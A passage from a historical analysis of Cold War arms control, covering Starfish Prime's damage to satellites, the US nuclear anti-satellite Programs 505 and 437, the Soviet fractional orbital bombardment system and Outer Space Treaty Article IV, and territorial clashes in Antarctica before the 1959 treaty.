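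Estimates of how many satellites Starfish Prime harmed range from three to eight. Chun says three. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in a passage the Stimson Center reproduces, names six: Ariel, Traac, Transit 4B, Injun, Telstar and the Soviet Kosmos 5. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, says seven failed within months. Porteous says the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The writers are partly counting different things, since a damaged satellite may keep working. Hess, for example, writes that Injun lasted a long time because its designers had allowed for more deterioration.

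The accounts also disagree about causes and timing. Chun blames the electromagnetic pulse for the damage to the satellites' solar panels, but the panels deteriorated over days and weeks, which fits damage from trapped electrons much better. Stassinopoulos says Telstar, which NASA launched the day after the explosion, was the first satellite to fail from accumulated radiation. Hess, writing within about a year of the test, says Telstar had more resistant cells and lasted a long time, whereas Traac and Transit 4B stopped within about a month. His account is more convincing because he includes output records for those two satellites' solar cells.

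How long the electrons remain depends on where the bomb explodes. Johnston Island is near the magnetic equator, so Starfish Prime put many of its electrons on low field lines, where they last longest. Hess found that electrons on lines that rise to about 1,900 kilometers above the equator lasted about a year on average. The Soviet explosion of October 28 took place farther north and filled higher lines, and its electrons lasted about a week. Porteous says the Starfish belt persisted for five years, and National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* says at least ten. With an average lifetime of one year, less than 1 percent of the electrons would remain after five years, so how long the belt lasted depends on how small a remnant is counted.

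### Why the explosions stopped

The last American and Soviet tests in the series took place in the autumn of 1962, about nine months before the treaty. As with atmospheric tests, the treaty can therefore explain only why testing never resumed, and there are three other possible explanations for that.

President Kennedy worried about the danger to astronauts and satellites. At a secret meeting less than a month after Starfish Prime, he asked whether more tests would "make a lunar journey prohibitive." He wanted to postpone any that might interfere with Wally Schirra's upcoming orbital flight and to cancel some of the others. He also saw little point in warning the Soviet Union about electrons in space "and then going ahead and doing it ourselves." This kind of danger to the space environment is central to the political scientist James Moltz's explanation of restraint in space.

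The danger to astronauts depended greatly on the size and altitude of the explosion. Hess calculated that an astronaut on a six-orbit flight a week after Starfish Prime would receive about one roentgen of radiation; a lethal dose was about 500. In the most intense part of the belt, an astronaut in a well-shielded capsule would receive 24 roentgens an hour, and the Apollo crews would cross that region in less than an hour. But Hess warned that larger explosions could make a belt more than a thousand times as intense, which would give the same astronaut a lethal dose in little more than a minute.

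Both governments therefore had good reason to avoid many large explosions at high altitude, but less reason to avoid small or low ones, and their conduct fits this. The United States resumed testing on October 25, after Schirra's flight on October 3, at the lower altitude of about 62 miles. The cosmonaut Gherman Titov had called the American tests an act of sabotage in space, but his government exploded its own weapons there three months after Starfish Prime. The United States postponed its tests because of the danger and probably changed them, but neither government stopped testing.

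Protest had a similar weakness. After the American series began in April 1962 with a test that was not in space, three thousand people demonstrated in Tokyo and police arrested more than three hundred at the American embassy in London. More than seven hundred British scientists asked governments to consult researchers before future experiments in space. The tests continued. Protest over fallout helps explain why Kennedy wanted a treaty, so it is partly a cause of the treaty rather than an alternative to it. It explains less well why governments would give up space tests in particular, since the public mainly feared radioactive material reaching the ground.

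The remaining explanation is that the military had learned what it needed to know. Buono writes that Starfish Prime gave its planners much of what they had hoped for, and the damage to satellites was obvious almost at once. But in its 1962 series the United States did not fly a ballistic missile through an explosion, as the Soviet Union tried to do. Hess, a NASA physicist, could not explain why electrons on the higher field lines disappeared so quickly. Stassinopoulos cautions that weapons with the same yield but different designs can have markedly different effects. Hess also wanted more small explosions in space for scientific research, preferably with international cooperation. So there was still some demand for tests after 1962, though Hess's wish to continue is weaker evidence than a request from the Pentagon would be.

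France and China complicate the case that the treaty restrained nuclear testing in space. Neither joined it, and both kept testing in the atmosphere, but neither exploded a weapon in space. They probably had less reason to, since they were still developing their first nuclear forces, but their example shows that a government could refrain from space tests without a legal ban.

The superpowers are a better test case because both had already exploded nuclear weapons in space and were still developing defenses that would use nuclear explosions there. They had stopped testing once before, during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, but the Soviet Union then resumed. The danger, the protests and what they had already learned made a second halt easier to accept, but the treaty is the most obvious reason it lasted.

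### Programs 505 and 437

The United States deployed two nuclear anti-satellite weapons in the 1960s, mainly because it feared that the Soviet Union would put bombs in orbit. In April 1962, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered the Army to adapt its Nike-Zeus missile for anti-satellite use within a year, according to *Nike Zeus*, an Army history. This became Program 505. The Air Force's Program 437, based on Johnston Island, used Thor missiles, which had also carried the bombs in the 1962 tests.

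| | Program 505 | Program 437 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch site | Kwajalein Atoll | Johnston Island |
| Missiles on alert | One | Usually two |
| Maximum altitude | 280 to 560 kilometers, depending on the source | About 1,300 kilometers |
| Main demonstration | Interception of an Agena rocket stage in May 1963 | Four test launches in 1964, three of them successful |
| Ready for use | August 1963 | June 1964 |
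| End of service | 1964 or 1966, depending on the source | Off alert in 1970, closed in 1974–75 |

The Army declared Program 505 operational on August 1, 1963, four days before the test ban was signed. The treaty did not noticeably slow Program 505 or Program 437. The January 1964 *Memorandum From the Secretary of Defense’s Assistant for Atomic Energy (Howard)* reported that in December 1963 McNamara had approved further spending on Program 437, and that the Army planned two more firings to certify Program 505's warhead.

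The resolution of October 1963 against bombs in orbit did not stop the work either. The United States had accepted that ban without inspection, and an interceptor gave it limited protection if Moscow cheated. Howard wrote that Program 437 needed about 36 hours of tracking data before an interception, and Chun gives a later figure of 6 to 12 hours. The crew then had to launch within a five-second window, so they prepared two missiles in case one failed. Two missiles might have destroyed one or two bombardment satellites, but not a large force.

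McNamara ordered the Army to deactivate Program 505 in 1964. The Thor could fly higher and carry a larger warhead, and the Air Force could use missiles it already had. Chun adds that McNamara did not want two services doing the same job. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Program 505* nevertheless says the Army's system remained operational until May 1966.

Program 437 took longer to end, for several reasons. Even a successful attack could have damaged American satellites, and Moscow might have taken it for the start of a nuclear war. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs and the United States Intelligence Board vetoed a flight that would have carried a camera instead of a warhead to photograph a Soviet satellite. The board feared that Moscow would see any launch from Johnston Island as a nuclear attack. The Vietnam War also took money and people from the program, the supply of Thors shrank, and heat and salt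 spray damaged the equipment. In 1969 the Air Force cut the unit's staff and moved the warheads from the missiles into storage.

Naval Gazing partly credits the Outer Space Treaty for the closure, since the ban on orbiting bombs had made a weapon against them less useful. The treaty may have contributed, but the Air Force kept the system on alert for more than three and a half years after the signing, and Chun's evidence points more directly to money and aging equipment. After 1970 the unit would have needed about a month to prepare a launch. The Space Review dates the program's end to 1974 and the removal of the equipment to 1975.

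### A legal weapon that nobody could fully test

Neither treaty banned these interceptors. The test ban forbids nuclear explosions in space, but not building a nuclear weapon, keeping it on alert or launching it without setting it off. American officials also held that the ban did not apply to the use of nuclear weapons in war. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. A Thor did neither, because it stayed on the ground until launch and then flew directly to its target, which took a little over eight minutes on a photographic flight in December 1965. A nuclear anti-satellite weapon stationed in orbit, which the United States says Russia is developing, would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

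Together, the treaties allowed the Air Force to deploy its weapon but not to test it in full. Every launch for Program 437 came after the test ban entered into force, and none carried a live warhead. In April 1965 a crew sent a dummy warhead within 0.89 nautical miles of an old Navy satellite, well inside the five miles at which engineers expected the real weapon to destroy its target. The test showed that the guidance worked, but not what a nuclear explosion would do to a bombardment satellite at that distance, especially one that Soviet engineers had built to resist radiation. Underground tests could expose equipment to X-rays but could not reproduce the trapping of electrons around the Earth. The treaties also allowed non-nuclear interceptors, which could legally be tested in full.

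Program 437 is the strongest evidence of restraint in the American record on space. The Air Force kept the weapon on alert for six years, and the United States had launched nuclear tests from the same island shortly before the ban, but the Air Force never tested the interceptor with a live warhead against a satellite. Unlike the ban on lunar bases, the test ban prohibited something the United States had recently done and still had a military reason to do.

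The Air Force may have given up little by forgoing a live test of Program 437. Starfish Prime had used the same type of rocket and the same W49 warhead, so the Air Force already knew that they worked together. Even without a treaty, Kennedy or Johnson might have refused permission for a high-altitude test because it could have damaged American satellites. But after learning that Starfish Prime had damaged satellites, the government still conducted two tests at a lower altitude, about 62 miles, in the autumn of 1962. The case that the treaty restrained the program would be stronger still if historians found an Air Force request for a live test that officials had rejected because of the treaty.

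The Soviet Union may have given up as much as the United States. Its engineers wanted nuclear interceptors around Moscow and had tested in space more recently than anyone. But without internal papers from after 1963, it is hard to tell whether they still wanted more test explosions or had learned enough from the K tests.

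## The Soviet orbital missile that was deployed

In 1968, a year after signing the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union deployed the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a nuclear missile designed to reach its target through orbit, and kept it until 1983. FOBS counts equally against the claim that the treaty kept an arms race out of orbit and the claim that neither superpower wanted an orbital weapon.

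### Three designs

Soviet military writers discussed bombs in orbit before the United Nations asked countries not to put them there. The CIA's *Soviet "Orbital Rockets"* describes a November 1961 article in the army newspaper *Red Star* in which two military theorists quoted an American prediction that satellites would soon carry hydrogen bombs. By 1962 three Soviet design bureaus were proposing missiles that would pass through orbit.

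Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched Sputnik, proposed the GR-1 ("global missile"). According to the Federation of American Scientists, it weighed 117 tons at launch and would carry a 2.2-megaton warhead at an altitude of 150 kilometers to get past American missile defenses. Vladimir Chelomei proposed the UR-200A. Mikhail Yangel proposed the R-36-O, an orbital version of his large R-36 intercontinental missile, which Western analysts called the SS-9.

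*Two Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Kawame, 2024), which relies on a technical history by Asif Siddiqi, explains why Yangel won. Korolev's GR-1 could not stand fueled for long because its cryogenic propellants boil away unless kept extremely cold. Korolev had also lost influence through the failures of another missile, the R-9A. Chelomei lost his patron when Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and a review commission then judged Yangel's R-36 better than Chelomei's UR-200. Yangel also needed the least new hardware, since he could add a braking stage to a missile he was already building.

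The GR-1 project ended in 1964, the year after the United Nations resolution against bombs in orbit. But Moscow continued with Yangel's design, so it chose between orbital missiles rather than abandoning them. Gyűrösi (2010), in *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program*, reports that the Soviet Union displayed the GR-1 in a Red Square parade although it had never flown, and that Western analysts believed it was in service.

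### Around the American radars

An intercontinental missile of the 1960s climbed to about 800 miles, while an orbital missile would stay at about 100, McNamara (1967) said in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*. The Earth's curve hides low objects from a distant radar, and Hughes (1967) calculated in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, a State Department intelligence note, that American radars would detect the missile only when it was about 1,000 nautical miles away. The early warning radars faced north, so they would not detect it at all if it flew over Antarctica and approached from the south.

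The flight times below are rough estimates. They assume a target 10,000 kilometers away by the northern route and an orbiting missile that covers about 455 kilometers of ground per minute, and they ignore the climb to orbit.

| | Ordinary missile, over the Arctic | Orbital missile, over the Arctic | Orbital missile, over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak altitude | About 800 miles | About 100 miles | About 100 miles |
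| Distance | 10,000 km | 10,000 km | 30,000 km |
| Flight time | About 30 minutes | About 22 minutes | About 66 minutes |
| Warning from the northern radars | About 15 minutes | About 4 minutes | None |

McNamara's remark that an orbital missile could arrive up to ten minutes sooner than an ordinary one therefore applies only to the northern route. On the southern route, an orbital missile would take about twice as long, but the United States might not know it was coming.

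The missile had to carry a braking rocket and fuel into orbit, which left less weight for the bomb. Kawame writes that the warhead made up 30 to 35 percent of the orbital payload, compared with 70 to 80 percent of an ordinary missile's reentry vehicle. McNamara put the warhead's yield at one to three megatons, and Hughes put it at up to five.

The orbital missile was also less accurate than the ordinary R-36. Hughes estimated that half its warheads would land within 1.5 to 3 nautical miles (2.8 to 5.6 kilometers) of the target, while Kawame cites a CIA estimate of about 800 meters for the ordinary R-36. The distance at which a bomb can destroy a missile silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. Even at the low end of Hughes's range, the error is 3.5 times as large, so the warhead would need about 43 times the yield to threaten the same silo. Gyűrösi gives a much smaller error of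 1,100 meters, which would require only about 2.6 times the yield. If Gyűrösi is right, the orbital missile was a better weapon than American officials believed in 1967, judging from a handful of tests.

### What the missile was for

McNamara thought the most likely targets were American bomber bases. The bombers on alert needed about 15 minutes' warning to escape, and a missile that avoided the radars could catch them on the ground. But the Soviet Union eventually deployed only 18 of these missiles, each with one warhead, and the United States had about 40 bomber bases. Hughes also suggested government and command centers as targets, which such a small force could have threatened more effectively.

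In the White House memorandum *Further Thoughts on FOBS*, Ginsburgh (1967) suggested another use for the orbital missiles: Soviet forces could explode a warhead over the United States every two minutes for about 35 minutes, making it unsafe for American missiles to fly through. Ordinary Soviet missiles would then keep the American missiles in their silos until bombers arrived to destroy them. The opening attack would take about 18 orbital missiles. The Soviet Union later deployed 18, though this may be a coincidence.

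Spurgeon Keeny, Ginsburgh's colleague, thought no Soviet planner would rely on this tactic because it would use up a large part of the Soviet missile force, nobody could predict how well it would work, and American bombers and submarines would attack in the meantime. Ginsburgh conceded that a surprise attack was unlikely in normal conditions, but he thought the Soviet decision to develop FOBS was "not militarily irrational." Unlike a permanently orbiting bomb, the missile had a plausible purpose, because it could wait in a silo and go into orbit only to attack.

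### Tests and deployment

American intelligence detected the first test in December 1965. Hughes lists three flights that did not reach orbit, then two failed orbital attempts beginning in September 1966. The first probable orbital success came in January 1967, the month the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty. Tests in March and May failed, but three more apparently succeeded in the weeks up to August 8. Hughes's list includes eight orbital attempts by that date, and Time's *The Space Bomb* counted eleven by early November, so three more seem to have followed.

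According to Kawame, the missile became operational in 1968 after its twentieth test, with 18 missiles in three units. Gyűrösi places their silos at Baikonur, in Soviet Central Asia. The treaty therefore did not stop the tests or prevent the deployment.

Kawame also reports, again citing Siddiqi, that the missiles did not carry nuclear warheads until 1972. The treaty does not explain the delay well, because it did not forbid armed missiles in silos and its terms did not change in 1972. Soviet leaders may have wanted closer control of the warheads or felt little urgency about the weapon.

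### The American reading of Article IV

On November 3, 1967, McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union was probably developing FOBS. Asked whether this worried him, he replied, "No, I am not concerned," according to The Michigan Daily's *McNamara Discloses New Soviet Weapon* (1967). He also said the missile did not violate the treaty, because it would travel "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit."

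Article IV's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit does not mention a full orbit. Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, pointed this out the next day in a memorandum to Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down before it does.

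Welsh was right about the physics, and the Soviet government had strengthened his case by publishing orbital data for the tests under the name Cosmos, which it gave to many of its satellites (Aviation Week, 1967).

In a cable to embassies that month, which is in the same White House file as Ginsburgh's memorandum, the State Department also argued that there was no evidence that any test had carried a nuclear weapon, and that the treaty did not prohibit testing a system that could carry one. It added that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The lack of a warhead is a much better argument, and Welsh himself accepted that launching an empty vehicle broke no rule.

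White House staff also drafted a statement for Senator Cooper, in which they argued that the treaty's purpose was to ban weapons that circled the Earth in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail, not missiles that would carry warheads through space only in a war. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* explains this argument well but wrongly attributes the text to McNamara. It goes further, concluding that in wartime a state could legally send a nuclear weapon around the Earth several times before bringing it down, but McNamara had told reporters that going around more than once would violate the agreement.

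In another memorandum, which The Space Review quotes, Keeny wrote that the Soviet missile was "clearly capable of multiple orbits" and that an empty vehicle circling several times would be as legal as one circling once. He wanted officials to say less about the difference until they had decided how to respond to a multiple-orbit test.

The disagreement mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because the treaty bans putting a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building a missile that could do so. Even on Welsh's reading, the Soviet Union could keep 18 armed missiles at Baikonur indefinitely. It would break the treaty only by launching one with a live warhead, which it would hardly do except in a nuclear war.

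### Why Washington did not object

American officials had political reasons to prefer the narrow reading. Kawame writes that they did not want to wreck a new treaty over a weapon they thought was poor, and needed Soviet cooperation on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Their critics had political reasons too. In a Senate speech, *The Orbital Bombing System*, Thurmond used the Soviet missile to argue that the missile defense planned against China should be directed at the Soviet Union instead.

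The Space Review suggests the narrow reading also protected America's nuclear interceptors, including Program 437. This is less convincing, because the interceptors never entered orbit, so they would have been legal even if Welsh had been right about FOBS.

The State Department told its embassies that the United States had rejected a FOBS of its own some years earlier but would "in no way" feel constrained by the treaty if it changed its mind. McNamara likewise said that development could start at any time. The United States responded to the Soviet system with new radars and did not build a matching weapon. That response is useful evidence about Gilpatric's 1962 warning that the United States would follow if Moscow put bombs in orbit, because FOBS was the closest Moscow came to doing so.

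### Whether the treaty changed the weapon

The Soviet Union would probably have chosen a fractional orbit without any treaty. Its designs were older than both the treaty and the 1963 resolution, and there was a military reason to bring the warhead down early. McNamara pointed out that another trip around the Earth would give the United States more warning and a chance to destroy the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* treats the word "fractional" as Moscow's way around the treaty, but McNamara introduced FOBS as an American name.

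Buono writes in *The Cosmic Bomb*, a chapter of *The Province of All Mankind*, that the Soviet Union never put a FOBS warhead in orbit. The treaty may have helped, but the Soviets had good reasons not to test with a live bomb anyway, since a failed braking rocket could have left it circling the Earth or dropped it on another country. If Soviet commanders ever asked for such a test and their government refused because of the treaty, that would be evidence that the treaty restrained the program.

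It is harder to know whether Soviet diplomats drafted the ban to leave room for FOBS. The treaty largely repeats the wording of the 1963 resolution, which governments adopted when the three Soviet designs were already under way. Banning nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles on the ground suited Moscow, but it also suited Washington, which had its own missiles to protect. The text alone therefore does not show that anyone wrote it with FOBS in mind. The American papers do show that officials interpreted the treaty to fit the Soviet missile after the fact.

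The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space* says that FOBS violated the spirit of the treaty. That is fair if the spirit was to keep nuclear weapons from passing through orbit at all. But if it was to keep bombs from orbiting overhead in peacetime, as the staff draft for Cooper argued, the Soviet Union respected it. On this second view, the treaty banned stationing bombs in orbit, which Moscow and Washington both had little interest in doing, and left legal the orbital weapon that Moscow wanted.

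### Why the Soviet Union gave it up

FOBS depended on surprise, and the United States soon made surprise more difficult. By November 1967 it was using over-the-horizon radars, which could detect missiles soon after launch whichever way they flew. Keeny reported that the radars had detected 105 of 109 launches. For a type of missile that resembled FOBS, they had detected 18 of 20 launches by day but only 13 of 18 at night. Ginsburgh replied that "high" confidence in strategic matters usually meant better than 97 percent. The Pentagon expected infrared satellites to provide a second source of warning starting in mid-1970.

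Missile submarines could also attack from unexpected directions, and Kawame treats them as a substitute for FOBS. Ginsburgh noted, however, that moving submarines into position could take days or weeks and might alert the United States, whereas an orbital missile could be launched from its silo without such preparation.

Better warning and more submarines explain why FOBS lost much of its value, but not why it lasted until 1983. If Kawame's dates are right, the Soviet Union first armed the missiles in 1972, two years after the satellites were due to start work. The SALT II agreement of 1979, in which both governments agreed to ban fractional orbital missiles by name, fits the timing better. Kawame writes that the Soviet Union also agreed to dismantle 12 of its 18 launchers and convert the remaining six to other uses.

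The United States never ratified SALT II, so no treaty in force required the Soviet Union to give up the launchers. Gyűrösi says that it decommissioned them under the agreement's terms anyway. This is modest evidence of restraint, because Moscow gave up a deployed weapon, but one that was already outdated. The separate ban in SALT II suggests that neither government thought the Outer Space Treaty had already outlawed FOBS.

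### China's tests and renewed demand

China worked on its own FOBS from 1965, and Trimble (2021) dates the program's cancellation to 1973. China did not join the Outer Space Treaty until 1983, so the treaty cannot have obliged it to stop.

China revived the concept in two tests in July and August 2021. According to the Financial Times reports that Kawame summarizes, a rocket traveled through orbit and released a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the atmosphere as it descends, and one glider missed its target by about 40 kilometers. The glider also appeared to launch a projectile in flight. China said it had tested a reusable space vehicle.

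Kawame argues that the projectile deserves more attention than the orbital path, because China can already reach the United States with ordinary missiles. Steering the projectile could in principle correct some of the errors that made the Soviet weapon inaccurate, but China's missed by 40 kilometers, so the problem was not yet solved.

Russia has also regained interest in the southern route. On May 12, 2026, it announced the second successful test of the Sarmat, a heavy missile. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein 2026) says the Sarmat is meant to fly the long way around the Earth because Russia fears American missile defenses, especially Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. The southern route would help against radars and ground-based interceptors that face north. It would help much less against orbiting interceptors, which pass over the whole Earth and could attack a missile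 soon after launch, whichever direction it flies.

The 1967 reading of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty still makes it hard to object to such weapons on legal grounds. When the State Department condemned Russia's new weapons for breaching the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it did not accuse Russia of violating Article IV. The Space Review suggests that the precedent set for FOBS may be part of the reason. Russia or China could keep an orbital missile in a silo without breaching the Outer Space Treaty, and SALT II, the only agreement to ban such missiles by name, never entered into force.

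## Soldiers and sovereignty in Antarctica before and after 1959

Armed forces had operated in Antarctica for years before the Antarctic Treaty, and Argentine and British parties there had already confronted each other with guns. Nothing similar had happened on the Moon, in orbit or on the ocean floor. The treaty can therefore be judged both on whether it stopped a military build-up and on whether it stopped clashes over territory. The evidence that it stopped clashes is much stronger.

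### Huts, flags and warning shots

By the 1950s Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, France, Argentina and Chile claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which points toward South America. Nobody lived there permanently, so a government supported its claim by landing people, building huts and protesting when a rival did the same, since silence might seem to accept the rival's claim.

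In December 1943 Britain sent a secret naval expedition, Operation Tabarin, to the region, mainly to strengthen its claim against Argentina's but also to keep enemy ships out of the harbors. The expedition set up its main base in an abandoned whaling station on Deception Island on February 3, 1944. Four days later, five men got ashore at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, but they could not establish a base because the master of the supply ship refused to take its unstrengthened hull into the ice.

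The United States sent a far larger force, about 4,700 men and 13 ships, on the Navy's Operation Highjump in the southern summer of 1946–47. The Navy mainly wanted to train crews and test equipment in extreme cold. A war with the Soviet Union might have spread to the Arctic, and Antarctica offered similar conditions far from Soviet territory. The Navy also wanted to strengthen the basis for future American claims. But the fleet left after one season, which is evidence that the Navy wanted a training ground rather than a permanent base.

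A British civilian party landed at Hope Bay on February 1, 1952, with stores to reopen a base. Argentines already ashore forced the party back onto its ship, according to Hansard (1952), Parliament's official record. The title of a report from Government House, Stanley, the Falklands governor's office, confirms that shots were fired over the landing party. The governor, Sir Miles Clifford, telegraphed London that this "presumably constitutes an act of war," according to History Today's *A Cold War*.

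Argentina immediately said that its commander had acted in error. Clifford went to Hope Bay in a frigate, and the British rebuilt their base without further trouble. In its written reply, reported in Hansard on March 3, Argentina confirmed that the commander had new instructions but repeated its claim to the territory.

A year later Britain used force. Argentina had kept a ten-man naval base on Deception Island since 1948, and in January 1953 it landed four men to start another. According to WordDisk's *Deception Island incident*, the British warship *Snipe* arrived five days later with a note accusing the men of trespassing. In February armed marines from the ship detained two Argentine sailors and destroyed the new Argentine hut and an empty Chilean one.

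### The Soviet stations

The Soviet Union established a large presence in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, a program of scientific cooperation from July 1957 to the end of 1958. By February 1958 it had five bases there and was setting up another. All of them were in the sector that Australia claimed, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), a joint estimate by American intelligence agencies. The Soviet government recognized no country's claim and asserted a right to take part in any settlement because a Russian expedition under Bellingshausen had explored the area in 1820.

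The intelligence analysts thought science was a major reason for the Soviet program in Antarctica. They had no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the potential value of the data, and knew of no submarine activity in the area. They thought it possible but unlikely that Moscow would one day want to test missiles or base submarines and aircraft there. They expected the Soviet stations to stay after the scientific program ended.

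This prospect alarmed Australia, New Zealand and Britain. In March 1958, President Eisenhower told his advisers that if the Soviet Union built a military base in Antarctica, the United States could remove it only by force.

### What American officials thought Antarctica was worth

American officials discussed Antarctica in many high-level meetings between 1953 and 1959. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) suggests that they may have spoken more openly because the issue did not seem urgent. If so, the records of these meetings are unusually good evidence of what the government wanted.

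Eisenhower was skeptical of claiming territory in Antarctica from the start. In January 1956 he asked what the United States would gain from it and said that before he bought a horse, he wanted to know what he would do with it "besides feed him." The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) also shows that the Council limited the American program to scientific purposes. In *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)* (1957), Boggs circulated a draft policy that described the continent's strategic significance as apparently "remote," though new technology might change that. The Antarctic Peninsula and the strait between it and South America had the most strategic value.

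Supplying a base would have been difficult. The same draft recommended that every station hold two years' supplies in case a relief expedition failed to get through. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that in June 1957 Eisenhower thought the United States would probably need no permanent stations after the scientific program, and that his defense secretary, Charles Wilson, complained about the expense.

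The armed services cared more about ownership. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, said in January 1958 that the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, its main Antarctic station, which lay in territory New Zealand claimed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records his worry that the Navy was "building a house on someone else's lot." The Joint Chiefs wanted to claim as much land as possible and keep the Soviet Union out of any joint administration.

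But Burke did not want a missile or bomber base. At the March meeting, Eisenhower raised the danger of a Soviet base, and Burke replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) show that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, disagreed about the long run. He said everyone accepted that military use was unlikely soon, but he was worried about the next twenty years or more. He compared Antarctica to Alaska, which had seemed to have little value when the United States bought it.

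Dulles argued for locking in a ban before the continent became useful. He also feared what a rival might do there, which lack of interest alone does not explain. But nobody at the meeting proposed answering a Soviet base with an American one. As with bombs in orbit, the ban could have prevented a build-up only if the Soviet Union wanted one, and American intelligence had found no sign that it did.

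Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation at the 1959 treaty conference, later gave a more urgent reason. In a passage quoted in *Cold Calculations*, he recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could reach southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctica. He was right about the geography, but missile submarines would soon be able to threaten the same places without an Antarctic base. The 1958 intelligence estimate and Burke's doubts are better evidence of military demand at the time than Phleger's recollection.

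### What the United States gave up

In June 1957 the National Security Council adopted a policy of announcing an American territorial claim once the scientific program was over. The draft had suggested announcing it on January 1, 1959. By March 1958 Secretary of State Dulles had decided that a wide claim would provoke rival claims and achieve little, and the government gave up the plan in favor of a treaty that would bar new claims.

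The treaty's ban on maneuvers also ruled out another exercise like Operation Highjump, but the Navy could still train in the Arctic, where it was more likely to have to fight.

American officials took more care to protect the military's role in supporting science. At a meeting on January 24, 1958, Burke pointed out that anyone could easily convert an airfield to military use, so "demilitarization" needed a careful definition. General Clyde Eddleman of the Army suggested banning only purely military uses. Paul Daniels, the State Department's Antarctic adviser, agreed and assured the Chiefs that operations like those already under way could continue, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). The treaty followed this approach, so the Navy could stay at McMurdo.

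Nuclear explosions caused the longest argument at the conference. All twelve delegations agreed from the beginning to ban weapons tests, and no government had planned one in Antarctica. But the United States wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for science and engineering. On October 19, 1959, Argentina proposed banning every kind of explosion. Its officials said the public was still upset about Argus, the American tests over the South Atlantic the year before. The Soviet Union eventually insisted on a complete ban or none at all.

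Phleger gave way on November 24, "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty." *Cold Calculations* shows that he conceded little. State Department officials had belatedly realized that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in Antarctic explosions, and the American program for peaceful nuclear explosions never drew up plans for any there. British officials had a more practical interest, since they thought part of the continent might be the best place to dump radioactive waste, but the treaty prohibited that too.

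The treaty's ban on disposing of radioactive waste later affected how the United States cleaned up a reactor site at McMurdo. Nuclear power remained legal, and the United States ran the reactor from 1962 to 1972, during which it malfunctioned 438 times. After inspectors found cracks, the Navy dismantled it and shipped it home, partly out of respect for the treaty. Crews then spent several summers removing contaminated soil, most of which went to a burial site in California. Without the treaty, the United States might still have cleaned up the site, but it would have had less reason to ship the soil home.

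### Fighting stopped at 60 degrees south

In public, Eisenhower justified a treaty more by the risk of territorial disputes than by the risk of missile bases. "We do not want Antarctica to become an object of political conflict," he said in May 1958, when he invited eleven other countries to negotiate (Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*).

The treaty deals with this problem by freezing the claims. No government has to renounce its claim or recognize anyone else's, but none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a government does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim or weaken a rival's. This removed the main reason for the confrontations of 1952 and 1953. Building a new hut on Deception Island no longer helped Argentina's claim, so Britain no longer needed to send marines to demolish it.

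Britain and Argentina remained rivals after 1959, so they are a good test of whether the Antarctic Treaty restrained its members. The table shows where they used force before and after the treaty took effect in 1961.

| Confrontation | Year | Approximate latitude | Inside the area the treaty now covers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope Bay | 1952 | 63° south | Yes |
| Deception Island | 1953 | 63° south | Yes |
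| Firing on the *Shackleton* | 1976 | 53° south | No |
| Falklands and South Georgia | 1982 | 51° to 55° south | No |
| Southern Thule | 1982 | 59½° south | No |

In February 1976 an Argentine destroyer fired three shots across the bows of the British research ship *Shackleton* and tried to force it into an Argentine port. MercoPress (2026) places the incident 78 miles south of the Falklands' Cape Pembroke, more than 400 miles north of the treaty area. Six years later the two countries fought a war over the Falklands and South Georgia, but they did not fight south of 60 degrees, and their delegates kept attending Antarctic Treaty meetings.

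Argentina and Britain were also willing to contest an icy, uninhabited island of little value where the treaty did not apply. Argentina quietly set up a station in 1976 on Southern Thule, less than 40 miles north of the treaty boundary, and British forces made it surrender on June 20, 1982, in the middle of winter. This weakens two other explanations for why the Falklands War did not extend to Antarctica, namely that the Falklands had inhabitants and mattered more to both governments, and that the Antarctic winter was closing in.

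This comparison doesn't isolate the treaty's effect, because Argentina's station on Southern Thule was a recent intrusion, while both countries had kept stations farther south for decades. The treaty may also have preserved a calm that had begun without it, much as the test ban preserved a halt in testing. The marines landed on Deception Island six years before the treaty, and governments had already set their claims aside temporarily during the International Geophysical Year. But American officials feared that the competition for territory would resume when the scientific program ended, and the treaty made the truce permanent.

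### Satellite antennas and the limits of inspection

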